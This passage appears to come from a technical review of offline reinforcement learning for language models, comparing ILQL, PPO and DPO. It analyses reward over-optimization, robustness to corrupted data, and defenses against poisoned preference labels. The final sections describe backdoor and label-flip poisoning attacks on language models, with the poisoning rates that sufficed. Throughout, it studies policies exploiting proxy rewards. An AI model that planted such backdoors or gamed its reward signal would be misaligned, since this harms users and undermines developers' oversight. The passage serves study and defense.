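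Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold reward, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

PPO reached about the same gold reward at any given distance from the starting model with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the settings.

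They also separate the effect of noise from the eventual decline. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected gold gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, half of each apparent improvement is real. The gold reward then grows more slowly than the proxy but never falls, so this kind of noise cannot explain the downturn.

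DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its curves have a similar shape. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a third direct method. They tried seven penalty strengths for each and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones.

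As the penalty weakened and models moved further from the reference, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most models performed best after training on only a quarter of the data, and the 1-billion-parameter models deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was less vulnerable than the other two, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. The PPO formula also fit these win rates well.

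Neither DPO's training loss nor the accuracy of its implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate, so Rafailov and colleagues could find the best point only by evaluating generated text. Correcting for response length didn't prevent the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

### Does ILQL over-optimize less?

Havrilla and colleagues write that ILQL was "significantly more robust to reward overfit" than PPO in their dialogue experiments. They describe this as a qualitative observation and give no curve or number for it. Their PPO runs overfit heavily when training went on too long or the KL penalty was too weak, and they used large batches and early stopping to prevent this.

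The comparison was also uneven because only PPO trained against a learned reward model, whose mistakes a policy can exploit. Part of ILQL's apparent advantage may come from training on human labels.

There is still reason to expect ILQL to offer some protection against reward over-optimization. PPO repeatedly searches for responses that the reward model scores highly, and each update starts from a policy that has already moved toward such responses. ILQL always starts from the same behavior model, so with weak steering it seldom produces responses that are very unlikely under that model.

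A simple calculation shows what stronger steering changes. Suppose that, across the tokens the behavior model might choose, the true advantages and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, with variances $v^2$ and $s^2$. Multiplying probabilities by $\exp(\beta \times \text{estimate})$ then shifts the averages to

$$\text{true advantage} = \beta v^2, \qquad \text{error} = \beta s^2.$$

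Real and false gains grow at the same rate, as in Gao and colleagues' noise model, and stronger steering still helps. But errors are probably larger for tokens that rarely or never appear in similar contexts, and a high $\beta$ can make such tokens common despite the conservatism term.

ILQL's training losses can't reveal this problem, because $\beta$ affects only generation.

No published study appears to have measured a full over-optimization curve for ILQL. The upvote experiment comes closest, since the values were trained on real votes and a separate model judged the replies. In that experiment, the score for one-step values falls from 6.23 to 0.09, while ILQL's keeps rising. Repeated updates may not explain this gap, because the two methods differed only in $\tau$, which was 0.5 for one-step values and 0.6 for ILQL. Once a model has almost no variety left, its score depends on how the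 judge model happens to rate a few particular replies. If the experiment were repeated with several training runs, ILQL's score might be the one that falls.

ILQL's high score may also be wrong, because the judge was a fairly small language model and may have mistakenly rated a near-constant reply highly. The experiment's results do not include KL divergence, which the PPO and DPO studies used to measure how far each model had moved from its starting point.

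Measuring how reply quality changes with KL divergence would take less compute for ILQL than for PPO or DPO, because a researcher could train the values once and then generate replies at many settings of $\beta$. They could record the KL divergence at each setting and have people or a stronger model judge the replies. Comparing ILQL with PPO at equal KL could still mislead. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL than choosing the best of several samples to achieve the same improvement, and they advise against using KL to compare different methods.

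### Corrupted data

Random labeling errors affect only rewards, but a dataset can also contain garbled inputs, wrong actions or events in the wrong order. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested offline algorithms on all of these errors, using three simulated walking robots. They added random noise to one part of the data in 30% of the steps, then tested the trained robots in a clean simulation.

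On their scale, 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert behavior. Averaging their scores over the three robots gives:

| Corrupted part | Imitation | CQL | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot observed | 21.5 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| What it did | 25.7 | 50.8 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| The reward | 23.8 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 70.5 |
| What happened next | 23.8 | 9.9 | 18.6 | 57.6 |

IQL was fairly robust to wrong rewards and actions. Across all four kinds of corruption, its performance fell 31% from its level on clean data, compared with 42% for CQL and over 60% for two methods that use large groups of Q-functions. Ordinary imitation lost only 0.4%, but its performance was low even on clean data.

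Further tests suggested that IQL's robustness comes mainly from its actor, which learns by weighted imitation, and less from the expectile. ILQL has no such actor, so it may be less robust. Its behavior model should be similarly stable, but ILQL also steers generation using Q-values for tokens outside the data.

Yang and colleagues also prove that corruption reduces IQL's expected return by at most

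$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}},$$

apart from ordinary imitation errors. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $N$ is the number of examples, $\zeta$ is the total amount of corruption and $M$ measures how well the data covers the policy's behavior. The bound goes to zero if the dataset grows faster than the corruption. But at $\gamma = 0.99$ the fraction in front is $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$, while the returns of two policies can differ by at most $200\,R_{\max}$. The guarantee therefore says something only when $M\zeta/N$ is below one in 10,000, so the experiments provide better evidence of robustness than the theorem does.

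IQL failed badly when the data recorded the wrong next state, and one robot's score fell to 1.3. A wrong next state can have a very different value from the right one, so some of the targets for Q were extreme, and squared error weights extreme targets heavily. Using the smaller of two Q-values made this worse by pushing the estimates steadily downward, although it helped with most other kinds of corruption.

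The repair, called Robust IQL, puts all observations on a common scale, takes a low estimate from a larger group of Q-functions instead of the minimum of two, and trains Q with the Huber loss. The Huber loss, which helped most, equals squared error for small differences but grows only linearly for large ones, so a single extreme target can't dominate. When the corruption was designed to do as much damage as possible, Robust IQL lost 22%, compared with 46% for ordinary IQL.

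The worst failure should matter less for text, because the next context within a single response can't be wrong. A conversation log can still contain a wrong next context if it drops a turn or attaches one customer's reply to another's conversation.

Adding the Huber loss to ILQL would be easy, but it could weaken safety training. Suppose a kind of reply is harmless 90% of the time, with a reward of 0, and gets a reward of −10 otherwise. Squared error gives it a value of −1. A Huber loss that becomes linear at a difference of 1 gives it a value of only −0.11, because it limits the influence of the rare bad outcomes. If the developer wants to prevent those outcomes, robustness to extreme rewards removes part of the useful signal.

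*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that both IQL and Robust IQL still lose substantial performance on robot tasks when observations, or several parts of the data at once, are corrupt. It improves both with an optimizer designed to find network weights that can change slightly while barely affecting the loss.

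### Poisoned preferences

An attacker can do damage by changing far fewer labels than random errors would have to affect, because the attacker chooses which ones to change. *SAFER* (2025) reviews earlier attacks on language models. In one, poisoning 0.5% of the preference data gave DPO models a backdoor, which is harmful behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In another, swapping 0.3% of the preference labels was enough to manipulate a model.

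Averaging gives ILQL no obvious protection against a backdoor. If every example with the trigger has a false label, there are no correct labels to offset them, and the network learns the attacker's preference as accurately as any other. Weak steering may limit the damage when the behavior model rarely writes the harmful reply, but an attacker who can add text to the dataset can also make that reply more common.

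Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a defense that does not need to identify the false labels. They study a simplified model whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features. Swapping the labels of a pair then always changes its contribution to the DPO gradient by

$$\lambda\,\big(\psi(x,y_c) - \psi(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\psi$ gives the features of a response and $\lambda$ is DPO's penalty coefficient. This change doesn't depend on how far training has progressed. The size of the difference is also the same whichever response carries the "chosen" label, so a developer can rank all the pairs by how much damage a swap could do before training begins.

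If at most $K$ labels may be false, the defense removes the $K$ pairs that could do the most damage. A milder version keeps them but gives them less weight. The attacker may have changed other pairs, but those can do less harm. However, the removed pairs may be correct, and they are the ones the model would have learned the most from. The experiments covered three public preference datasets and mainly used linear models, with only preliminary tests on small nonlinear ones.

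The same idea could in principle work for ILQL with labels of $+1$ and $-1$. If the value at the last token were linear in the same features, swapping a pair's labels would change the gradient of the squared error by $4\,(\psi(x,y_c) - \psi(x,y_r))$, so the ranking of the pairs would be identical. In a real value network, the features change during training and bootstrapping spreads errors from swapped labels to earlier tokens, so the defense would need testing.

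ILQL's separate networks can make it easier to recover from an attack. The original design trains the behavior model on all the text without using the rewards, so swapped labels can corrupt only the value model. A developer who discovers the swapped labels can correct them and retrain only that model. If the attacker also added harmful text, the behavior model has learned to imitate it and needs retraining too.
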